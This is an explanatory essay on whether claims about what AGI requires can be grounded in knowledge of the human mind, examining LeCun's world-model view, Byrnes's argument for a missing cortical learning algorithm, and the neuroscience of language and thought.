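# Whether human intelligence is understood well enough to say what AGI requires

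## What it means to say that AGI requires something

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of cognitive work that people can. Definitions differ, and people disagree about how close such a system is. In many of their arguments, they claim that general intelligence depends on some feature of human thinking and conclude that a machine must have it too. That conclusion is a requirement claim, meaning a claim that AGI must have, or cannot be built without, a certain ability, mechanism or resource.

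Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and the founder of the company AMI Labs, makes a claim of this kind about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At a panel in Seoul in October 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). On this view, LLMs capture the knowledge in text, images and video well enough, but they do not reliably grasp physical cause and effect, and they lack a world model, a system that predicts how an action will change the world and so makes planning possible. LeCun was blunter in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026). He said that an industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs will reach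 human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that today's LLMs are already AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they distinguish what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have through evolution, and they place the body in the second group. Their example is Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. But Hawking had an ordinary body until early adulthood, so his case shows that a mind can continue with very little movement, and leaves open whether one could form that way. Chen, Belkin and colleagues also think a machine need not copy the human cognitive architecture, since the brain is one of many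 possible architectures. A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of a mind, which includes its parts, what each does and how they exchange information.

Chen's group and LeCun may mean different things by human-level intelligence. If they mean the same thing, at least one of them is wrong.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technology could set off arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious.

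The phrase spread from a book that Ben Goertzel edited. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls working on the book in "2002 or so" and wanting a title less controversial than "Real AI". Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. The book described AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created.

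These definitions have different requirements. The book's wording excludes any machine without self-understanding, however much it can do, while Gubrud's requires self-understanding only if some job calls for it. But Gubrud's wording, read literally, would exclude any machine simpler than a brain, even if it did all the work.

Later definitions differed more widely. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes a "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which a machine passes by entering a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee. Under that test, AGI requires a body, or at least a robot arm, by definition. But machines kept struggling with physical objects, and according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, common definitions then stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean the ability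 to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter instead requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Chen's group comes from this choice. LeCun's evidence, as Jo reports it, is that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. That is a serious failing by the standard of the coffee test, but hardly a failing at all if AGI means work done at a screen. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to lowering the bar. He argues that defining AGI by economic output or benchmark scores (results on standard tests) loses the generality that was central to the original definitions.

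The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Cognitive abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. Most of this objection doesn't apply to a definition of AGI based on the human range of abilities, which requires only the mix of strengths that people have.

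### Three meanings of "requires"

Even with the definition fixed, "AGI requires X" can mean at least three things.

A *logical requirement* follows from the definition of AGI, sometimes with the help of a proof. If AGI is by definition able to learn new kinds of work, then it requires learning, and no experiment could show otherwise.

A *physical requirement* is one that every system anyone could build must meet, even if exceptions are logically possible. For example, a machine could in principle hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a finished table, but the table would be too large to store. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^4000 strings of a thousand words, and the observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but even the sensible ones would be far too many to store. Any real machine therefore has to work out its replies in some more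 compact way.

A *route requirement* applies only to people who follow a particular method. Developers who keep training LLMs as they do now might need an additional ingredient to reach AGI, while developers using another method might not. Experiments with the method can provide evidence about whether such a requirement holds, and the requirement may no longer apply if the method changes.

Arguments about world models show how easily a requirement of one route to AGI can be mistaken for a requirement of AGI itself. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of a May 2025 interview in which LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". His claim is about one route, and "just" limits it to scaling alone. AMI Labs states its founding belief as a claim about intelligence itself: "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." Clumsy robots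 and current models' unreliable physical reasoning support only the claim about the route, because they leave open whether some other system, or a later LLM, could become generally intelligent without starting from the senses.

There is also a real proof in this area, and what it proves is instructive. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They offer the agent either-or goals in which the two options are incompatible. Its choice of action reveals which option is likelier to succeed, and from enough such choices an algorithm can estimate *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the estimate is at most

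$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an outcome follows an action half the time, a flawless agent (δ = 0) that can manage 51 sub-goals must have learned that probability to within 0.1. One that can manage 5,001 sub-goals must have learned it to within 0.01. So an agent that is good at long tasks must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture or training, though this requirement does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results.

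The proof covers only environments that are finite, have fixed rules and are fully visible to the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly at random, though such agents yield poorer estimates.

This theorem is about as close as the field comes to a logical requirement with some content. But it proves only that the agent must have information about its environment that can be recovered from its choices. Richens and colleagues are explicit that the agent might not use this information to plan. The theorem doesn't require a separate prediction module or training on video, and an LLM that met its conditions would contain a world model in the same sense. The term "world model" is loose enough to hide the difference between having this information and having a purpose-built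 model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and even a bare policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model. A purpose-built world model may well be the better engineering choice, as Richens and colleagues suggest, for reasons such as safety and needing less data, but that would make it a better route to AGI rather than a requirement.

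### The form the arguments share

Most arguments from the human mind to the prospects of AI fit one pattern:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Humans are generally intelligent because of X.
3. Nothing else would do in place of X.
4. Present AI lacks X.
5. So present AI is not on the way to AGI.

For LeCun, X is a model of the physical world. Other authors put in a learning algorithm, a body or a kind of understanding.

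Premise 1 requires a definition and some measurement of what people can do, and it is generally accepted apart from objections like Gopnik's. Premise 2 is a causal claim about people. It requires evidence from brain injuries, child development or comparisons with other animals that removing or altering X changes general intelligence. Finding X in every intelligent person is not enough, because intelligent people also share features, such as a liver, that don't explain their intelligence.

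The claim that nothing could replace X is much harder to support, because it covers systems that nobody has built, and a single working system without X would refute it. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and admits that the field works from "a sample of one". To address this, Bakshi proposes keeping a constraint only if a system without it, human or not, would fail to meet the definition of general intelligence. This is the right test, but passing it takes a proof or a well-confirmed theory of what makes intelligence possible, and observing more humans does not by itself provide either.

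Evaluating premise 4 requires testing current systems and inspecting their internals. The resulting evidence goes out of date quickly, and a system may have X even if nobody designed it in. For example, Richens and colleagues point to growing evidence that agents built without a world model learn one anyway.

Premises 3 and 4 establish only that present AI is not yet AGI. To show that it is not on the way to AGI, the argument also needs the premise that continuing with present methods will not produce X. Authors often leave this premise unstated, and it is usually the one their opponents dispute.

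### Ideas the arguments rely on

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and what physical material it is made of. Two people adding up a bill compute the same sum even if one works in columns and the other uses an abacus. "AGI must be able to learn new jobs" is a claim about what a system computes, "AGI must learn by the brain's method" is about the algorithm, and "AGI must have living neurons" is about the material. Burnell and colleagues deliberately stay at the first level, assessing what a system can accomplish while remaining neutral on how it does so.

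The human brain is an existence proof, or working example, that shows a physical object can be generally intelligent. It does not show that general intelligence must work the way the brain does, just as birds showed that flight was possible but not that it requires flapping wings.

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer can all serve as money, though they have almost nothing physical in common. People usually cite the thesis against premise 3, because it makes substitutes for X more likely. Bakshi instead uses it to argue that if the features that matter to law or economics are not features of any particular mechanism, a better computing architecture does not automatically supply them. The thesis leaves open how many mechanisms would work in a given case, and sometimes there may be only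 one.

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several incompatible theories equally well. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer tend to come on at the same instant. Records of when each comes on cannot show whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp. Richens and colleagues note the same ambiguity for almost any pair of simultaneous variables in the environments they study. Unplugging the lamp would show which theory is right. Researchers who study the human mind can seldom disable one part of it without affecting the rest, so underdetermination is a persistent problem for premise 2.

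Premise 4 depends on what present AI is, and present AI is trained to do more than predict the next word. Developers first split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have a neural network guess each token from those before it. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. Developers then train the network on examples of good answers, then on people's judgements of which answers are better, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the algorithm makes the outputs that led to success more probable. Many models also take in images and sound. Developers normally fix the parameters before release, so a model can use the current conversation but does not by itself acquire lasting knowledge from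 it. The ability to acquire such knowledge is called continual learning.

The debate over what AGI requires includes five positions. Some researchers think the brain runs a learning algorithm that AI still lacks, and that progress depends on finding it. Others cite evidence that language and thought are separate in the brain, and conclude that a system can be skilled with text without being able to think. A third group uses people as the benchmark, either for the abilities a machine must match or for the computing power it will need. The most pessimistic researchers hold that machine learning cannot reproduce human cognition at all. The fifth position, opposed to the other four, is that engineers can build AGI without first having a theory of the mind.

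## The view that the brain runs a learning algorithm AI still lacks

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, thinks that AGI depends on an algorithm nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that the human brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. He restated the claim in December in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), writing that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that is centred on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and is more powerful than LLMs.

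Byrnes has a demanding standard for AGI. The system must be able to write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any human help. Very few individuals have done this, but groups of people do it unaided, and he expects the same of groups of AGIs. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

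### From one brain design to a missing algorithm

In Byrnes's description, the cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. It starts with random settings and uses more or less the same method to learn everything from vision to planning a business. If he is right, the cortex shows that a learning algorithm can scale to general intelligence. For readers who doubt this account of the cortex, he argues that the whole brain's algorithm must still be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome.

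*The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, an essay on machine consciousness, gives the relevant figures. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and the adult brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, which gives the whole genome a capacity of

$$3\times10^{9}\times 2 = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

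Storing a single bit for each synapse, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 10^14 bits, or about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Storing which of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 600,000 times the genome's capacity in total. So the genome cannot contain a list of the adult brain's connections. They must come from rules of growth, experience, or a mixture of the two.

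The genome could still hold much more than a learning algorithm. A rule such as "connect each cell of this type to the nearest cells of that type" takes little information but fixes a huge number of synapses, and 750 megabytes has room for a lot of rules. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who replied to *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of a modern LLM. At 3,000 characters a page, the genome could hold more than 8,000 such guides. The space available for the brain is smaller, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body and much of its DNA has no known function. But another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover, and those would fit easily.

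The calculation also doesn't distinguish brains from LLMs. A short program and a lot of text produce an LLM's billions of parameters, much as a small genome and years of experience produce a brain's synapses. The genome step supports only the claim that adults learned most of what they know, which hardly anyone in this debate denies.

Byrnes puts more weight on an argument from rocket engineering than on the one from the genome. Our ancestors did nothing much like rocket engineering, so evolution cannot have built assumptions about rockets into the brain. Any built-in assumptions that help must be very general, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things, and Byrnes doubts that an algorithm with such general assumptions could be very intricate. This argument is better, but it isn't decisive. File-compression programs are also built on little more than the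 assumption that files contain patterns, yet the best of them have many thousands of lines of code.

Byrnes next argues that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. The two lineages split perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for evolving complicated new machinery, so human intelligence probably came from enlarging and adjusting what was already there. But the older machinery had hundreds of millions of years to become complicated. The argument is also awkward for Byrnes because, if a bigger version of an ape's brain can do science, then scaling up an existing design can produce abilities that the smaller version barely had. People who expect LLMs to reach AGI say roughly the same about LLMs.

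The last step is the most persuasive. Humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any change to the design of their brains. Eight billion people share that design, and it lets a person learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours. AI developers, by contrast, put a lot of work into adapting their systems to each new field. Many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think AIs will take over that work. Byrnes thinks a real AGI would make the work unnecessary by figuring out the new field itself.

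One commenter saw little practical difference, as long as the AIs can adapt themselves quickly and cheaply, and pointed out that people have to go to school too. Byrnes replied that preparing an LLM to run a restaurant might require collecting the emails and files of many successful restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant to practise in. No human owner has needed these, and sometimes the data does not exist.

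One difficulty with this step is that people with essentially the same brains went without farming for most of the last 300,000 years. The brain's design evidently needed something more, such as accumulated knowledge or a better climate, before it produced anything on Byrnes's list. Byrnes has a partial answer in Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without exposure to a grammatical language. An LLM trained on text with no grammar would not start writing grammatically. The children clearly brought something that LLMs lack, but it may not have been a general learning algorithm. The psychologist Steven Pinker has used the same case as evidence for an inborn instinct specific to language, which is close to the opposite of Byrnes's view.

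### How uniform the cortex is

The idea of a uniform cortex is older than this debate. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, performs the same basic operation. In his view, whether an area handles sight or hearing depends on where its inputs come from and where its outputs go.

Mriganka Sur's group at MIT found support for this in ferrets. Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through a relay station called the thalamus. In newborn ferrets, the researchers cut off the sound input to the auditory part of the thalamus, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the vacant space. The auditory cortex, now receiving signals from the eyes, developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles and were arranged in a map similar to the one in the visual cortex. In an experiment published in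 2000, the group rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights.

So auditory cortex can learn to do much of what visual cortex does, though not as well. The map was less orderly than a normal one, and the animals saw less sharply with the rewired side. Both areas also process sensory input, which leaves open whether the regions involved in planning or reasoning use the same method.

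There is plenty of evidence on the other side. By 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann had divided the cortex into dozens of areas by the appearance of their cell layers. The main motor area has almost no fourth layer, for example, while the main visual area has a thick one. Genes begin to mark out these areas before the cortex receives any signals from the senses. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) emphasises how diverse the brain's cells are, in contrast to the 1943 model of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated each neuron as a device that is either on or off. Some knowledge also seems to be present at birth, since newborn babies prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces.

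Byrnes can accept most of this, because he claims only that the cortex is "more-or-less" uniform, not the whole brain. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which produces little of use at birth and improves with experience, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies inborn drives and reflexes. He assigns much of the brain's innate structure to the steering subsystem. His example of complexity an AGI could do without is the part of the brain's program that determines which muscles to contract to vomit.

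That answers the evidence from newborns better than the evidence from anatomy. The differences between areas of the cortex might be different settings of one algorithm, as when engineers give the layers of a neural network different sizes, or they might be evidence of several algorithms. Telling these apart requires knowing what the circuits compute. Byrnes has debated the question for years. His post *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020) argues against Marcus, who believes the mind has much more innate structure. Byrnes later added a warning that the post contains mistakes from early in his study of neuroscience.

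Even if the cortex is uniform, what AI lacks might be outside it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help select actions) thought the cortex does roughly what an LLM does, which is to build a predictive model of the world. On that view, LLMs lack an equivalent of the structures below the cortex, and AGI will look like an LLM with extra parts. Another commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

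Byrnes replied that the other structures are either irrelevant to LLMs or do things that AI researchers already know about and use where they help, such as learning to predict future rewards. He may be right, but his reply depends on knowing what each structure contributes, and their roles are not that clearly separated. Damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, disrupts some of the simplest learning, such as coming to blink at a tone that is followed by a puff of air. In Asterisk's account, Byrnes's learning subsystem includes the cerebellum, hippocampus and striatum as well as the neocortex, and Byrnes says in a footnote that the cortex works in conjunction with the thalamus and basal ganglia. An algorithm spread over so many structures could still be simple, but Mountcastle's proposal and the ferret experiments are not evidence that it is.

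### Whether imitation can teach a machine to keep learning

In the second half of his case, Byrnes (2026) argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that LLMs still get most of their ability from imitating human text rather than from reinforcement learning. One reason is that imitation provides more information. A thousand tokens of text give a network a thousand corrections, while a pass-or-fail verdict on a thousand-token answer gives it at most one bit.

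He thinks an LLM cannot learn continually through imitation alone. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* agrees that people are still better at continual learning than AI, but disagrees with him about whether LLMs could acquire this ability from the training they already get.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates the problem with a network that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. Over a million rounds, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, and the network keeps improving. Suppose developers train a second network to imitate the first one's moves throughout this process, then freeze the second network's weights. To imitate a learner properly, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing any weights of its own. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, because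 the only way to find out what a learning algorithm arrives at after millions of steps is to run it, and running it is no longer imitation.

Byrnes argues that an LLM's notes to itself can't substitute for changes to its network. He imagines an LLM trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then allowed to read linear algebra textbooks and write unlimited notes. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Textbooks explain matrices, eigenvectors and other concepts in terms of one another, and an LLM has to make sense of them within a single pass through its layers each time it produces a token. The notes would not help, because an unchanged network could not follow them any better than the textbooks. A human student could follow her notes after a few weeks, but only because studying had changed her brain.

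The commenter who had raised the point about notes was not persuaded, arguing that a model could write explanations that its own early layers can process quickly. Reinforcement learning could train it to do this and to detect when an explanation isn't working. The results of processing those explanations stay in the model's working memory, where they could partly substitute for changed weights. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but disagreed about whether larger ones would, and nobody has run the experiment.

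For now Byrnes relies on less direct evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and LLMs are more likely to fail on unusual private software whose concepts appear nowhere on the internet. This evidence fits his view, but it equally fits the milder view that LLMs can learn from what they read during use, though less effectively than from training.

Published experiments have not settled the matter. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* describes a network (the student) trained on the learning history of another agent (the teacher). A commenter who cited the paper thought the student had outperformed everything it had seen the teacher do. Byrnes replied that the graph probably stopped long before the teacher's training did, so the student may simply have copied better play from later in that training. The commenter conceded this but still thought,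 with less confidence, that the paper's results on unfamiliar tasks counted against Byrnes. Byrnes proposed a cleaner test, which would cut off the training data while the teacher is still improving and check whether the student keeps improving on its own.

Even if Byrnes is right about frozen networks, developers could add a procedure that updates an LLM's weights as it works. In February 2026, for example, Sakana AI published a method in which one network reads a document and directly produces a small set of weight changes for an LLM. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. He accepts that a system that kept retraining itself on its own output would qualify, but he expects that a closed group of LLMs could never get useful new concepts into their own weights this way. His wider conclusion depends on that claim, and he gives no argument for it in the post. Without it, his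 argument shows only that one route to AGI, imitation followed by freezing the weights, requires an addition. Another commenter thought that even this conclusion misidentifies the cause, because the network's design limits the number of steps in each pass regardless of the training method.

It is also unclear how much continual learning AGI would need. The commenter who defended notes argued that AIs could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because the field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left. Byrnes's example of a billion-dollar company might well require more continual learning than that.

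### Predictions about an algorithm nobody has seen

The first of three unusually definite predictions in *Foom & Doom 1* is that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever data, reinforcement learning or supporting software developers add, "not with anything else, not soon, not ever". Byrnes does not argue for this in the post and says he could be wrong.

The second is that human-level AGI running at human speed will need only about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, and that this will be enough even to train it from scratch. He estimates that training will take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new kind of AI would take about 2 × 10^22. Byrnes expects that researchers would in practice use at least ten data-centre chips and finish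 in perhaps a couple of weeks.

Third, Byrnes predicts that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive results of the new approach from superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that LLMs lead the way, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. In calendar time, Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years, and possibly no time at all. He is much vaguer about when it will start, and says "probably 5 to 25 years".

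These figures are precise, yet Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of contradictory theories of its layers, and the simulations based on them are toys. He takes this as support for his view, because a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that does what people do, and no such program exists, so there must be something left to discover. But if nobody knows the algorithm, nobody knows how much computation it needs or how many parts it has. He describes the gaming-GPU figure as a guess based largely on opinions about what the brain computes, and the figure of 0 to 30 person-years rests mainly on the idea of a simple core. The human brain shows that about 20 watts of power and a couple of decades of experience can be enough for human intelligence, but not how long engineers would spend on versions that only half work.

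Greenblatt's main objection is that before anyone has the complete algorithm, they will have a worse and more expensive version, which they will probably combine with LLMs, so progress should be more gradual than Byrnes expects. A simple core does not guarantee quick development, since LLMs have one and still took years of research. Greenblatt also thinks the brain is far more complicated than an LLM, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch. Developers could also get useful results sooner by combining the new algorithm with imitation of human text, whether or not the brain learns that way.

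Byrnes doubts that the mixture would help. In his thought experiment, a module installed in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever Bob says whenever the same situation comes up. He expects this would get in the way of her understanding. He grants that predicting what Bob would say is useful, but considers it a different skill. Greenblatt answered that LLMs are not limited to such parroting, since training on random public code improves them in all kinds of other contexts, and that people learn from one another in a similar way. Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because the question is whether engineers can find some use for human data, and attaching a clumsy module to a brain is only one way of trying.

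They also drew different lessons from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself Go and chess without human examples. Byrnes thinks it shows that most of the work is getting from nothing to the level of a skilled player, and that going far beyond takes very little more. Greenblatt estimated from data on a closely related program that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level of Go would take 30 to 300 times more computation. Byrnes compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaZero, which were decent players until a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt replied that if the comparison holds, LLMs would already be doing a substantial share of human work when the new approach arrived, and beating the best humans would take vast computing resources, far more than one gaming GPU.

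Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm should consist of many separate improvements, and a machine with some of them should already be somewhat intelligent. Someone else pointed out that this may not hold for engineers who copy a finished design. The modern steam engine developed step by step from cruder engines, but a person who copies one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes's own answer is that LLMs can already do so much that a new approach will attract attention only when it does things they can't, and by then he thinks it will be almost finished. That makes the third prediction easier to defend, but it also places most of the research before that point, and he doesn't estimate how much there will be.

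Nobody has found the algorithm after decades of work and billions of dollars. Byrnes answers that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to find. His examples are wheeled suitcases, which people could have made much earlier than they did, and the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems have since helped to prove the hypothesis. These examples show only that a late discovery is possible. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with modest computing power goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks. He also gave about a 65% chance that AGI, if it comes before 2035, comes basically from scaling LLMs.

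## The argument that language is separate from thought in the brain

Byrnes's case depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. The argument from language instead starts from measurements of which parts of the brain respond when people read, calculate or reason, and of what people can still do after a stroke has destroyed some of those parts. In 2025 the essayist Benjamin Riley used these findings to argue that LLMs are not a path to AGI.

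### The language network

In their *Nature* review *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) describe a set of connected areas on the left side of the brain that they call the language network. These areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are active both when people understand language and when they produce it. They respond most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to lists of made-up words such as "blunker". This pattern suggests that the network handles both word meanings and grammar.

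Researchers locate the language network separately in each person. A volunteer reads sentences and then strings of made-up words in an MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. The volunteer then does sums or logic puzzles, and the researchers check whether the same areas respond. This precision matters because the network lies very close to areas with other functions, and many earlier studies had reported activity in language regions while people did arithmetic.

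According to Fedorenko and her co-authors, the language network is largely inactive when people do arithmetic or logic, read computer code, or think about other people's beliefs. Instead, the multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult task, including mathematics and unfamiliar problems, and the theory of mind network responds when people reason about what others think.

Language areas do respond during some nonverbal tasks. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, volunteers judged whether drawings showed plausible events, and their language areas responded, though less than they did to sentences. But two people with severe language loss judged the drawings almost as well as healthy people did, so an area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino,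 Umejima and colleagues (2025) scanned native users of Japanese Sign Language as they solved picture puzzles. They hold that language is critically involved in conscious thinking, but scans alone cannot establish that.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

Better evidence about what thinking requires comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia. The men could not reliably tell whether "The man killed the lion" described a picture of a man killing a lion or one of a lion killing a man. They each scored between 32 and 49 on 100 such sentences, while guessing would give about 50.

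Yet all three could do mathematics that depends on structure in a similar way. The tests included pairs such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, in which the order of the numbers matters, as the order of the nouns does in the sentence about the lion. Other tests used brackets, as in 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where working from left to right gives 24 instead of the correct 6. But each man could still match at least 57 of 66 words to the right picture, so the results are stronger evidence about grammar than about words.

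Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended the finding to logic. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, they tested two people whose strokes had severely damaged their ability to understand and produce language. The participants saw two lists of numbers and had to find the rule that turned one into the other, such as reversing the order or removing every number above a certain value. They did as well as a control group and used gestures or sketches to explain the rules they had found.

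The same researchers scanned healthy adults and found that the language network took no part in finding such rules or judging if-then arguments. The multiple demand network responded when people looked for rules but, to the researchers' surprise, apparently not when they judged the arguments. The scans were good evidence that deduction happens outside the language network, but left it less clear where.

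The often-repeated claim that people with aphasia can play chess has much weaker support. The McGovern Institute's *Can we think without language* (2019) mentions that some play in their spare time, and that the composer Vissarion Shebalin kept writing music after a stroke. These are anecdotes, without measurements of how well anyone played before and after losing language.

Studies of two or three patients can refute the claim that reasoning always needs language, because one person who reasons well without it is enough. Larger studies can show how often the two abilities fail together. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* found that people with worse aphasia after a stroke tended to be worse at exact arithmetic, though not at estimating quantities. Fedorenko and her co-authors expect some overlap of this kind,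 because one stroke can easily damage neighbouring areas. It is also possible that most people rely partly on language for exact arithmetic, for example to remember multiplication tables, while some can manage without it.

All these patients had used language for decades before their strokes, so their cases cannot show whether a mind could develop without it. Some deaf children with hearing parents provide a closer test, because they grow up for years with little or no access to speech or sign. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, but that some kinds of reasoning develop late and many aspects of cognition suffer.

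At least in humans, thinking can also be impaired when language is good. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have varying degrees of intellectual disability but nearly typical language, and some people with brain damage speak fluently but struggle to solve problems.

Watumull disagrees with the review about what language is for, arguing in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and serves mainly for communicating with oneself. This view is close to Noam Chomsky's. It is hard to reconcile with the patients' ability to reason unless "language" means some deeper system that survived their strokes. In that case, the view is compatible with the finding that people can reason without usable words and sentences.

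### Riley's inference

In *Large Language Mistake*, published in The Verge in November 2025, Riley, the founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, argues that human thinking is largely independent of language, so we have little reason to expect more sophisticated language models to match human intelligence. Riley calls LLMs "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language". The blogger rollofthedice2 reports in *The Larger Language Mistake* that LeCun and Gopnik praised Riley's essay and that a US federal court cited it within days.

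The argument has four steps:

1. In people, thinking does not depend on language.
2. LLMs are models of language.
3. So LLMs model something other than thinking.
4. So making them better gives little reason to expect intelligence.

The first step is well supported for adults, at least on the tasks researchers have tried. But "language" means something different in the second step. In the brain studies, it means the ability to turn thoughts into words and words into thoughts. An LLM, however, learns from text, which people produce using everything they know and every kind of reasoning they can do. Nobody could write a proof or a police report, for example, with the language network alone.

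The separation in the brain makes Riley's third step harder to defend. Suppose a document contains "347 × 29 =" followed by "10,063". Knowledge of words and grammar is not enough to predict those digits, since arithmetic barely involves the language network. A model that reliably gets such products right, including ones it has never seen, must have learned something about multiplication. If language and thought are separate, predicting text well takes more than language. A model can still predict a lot of text by cruder means, such as learning which words tend to occur together, so good prediction on average does not show how much it has learned about the text's subject.

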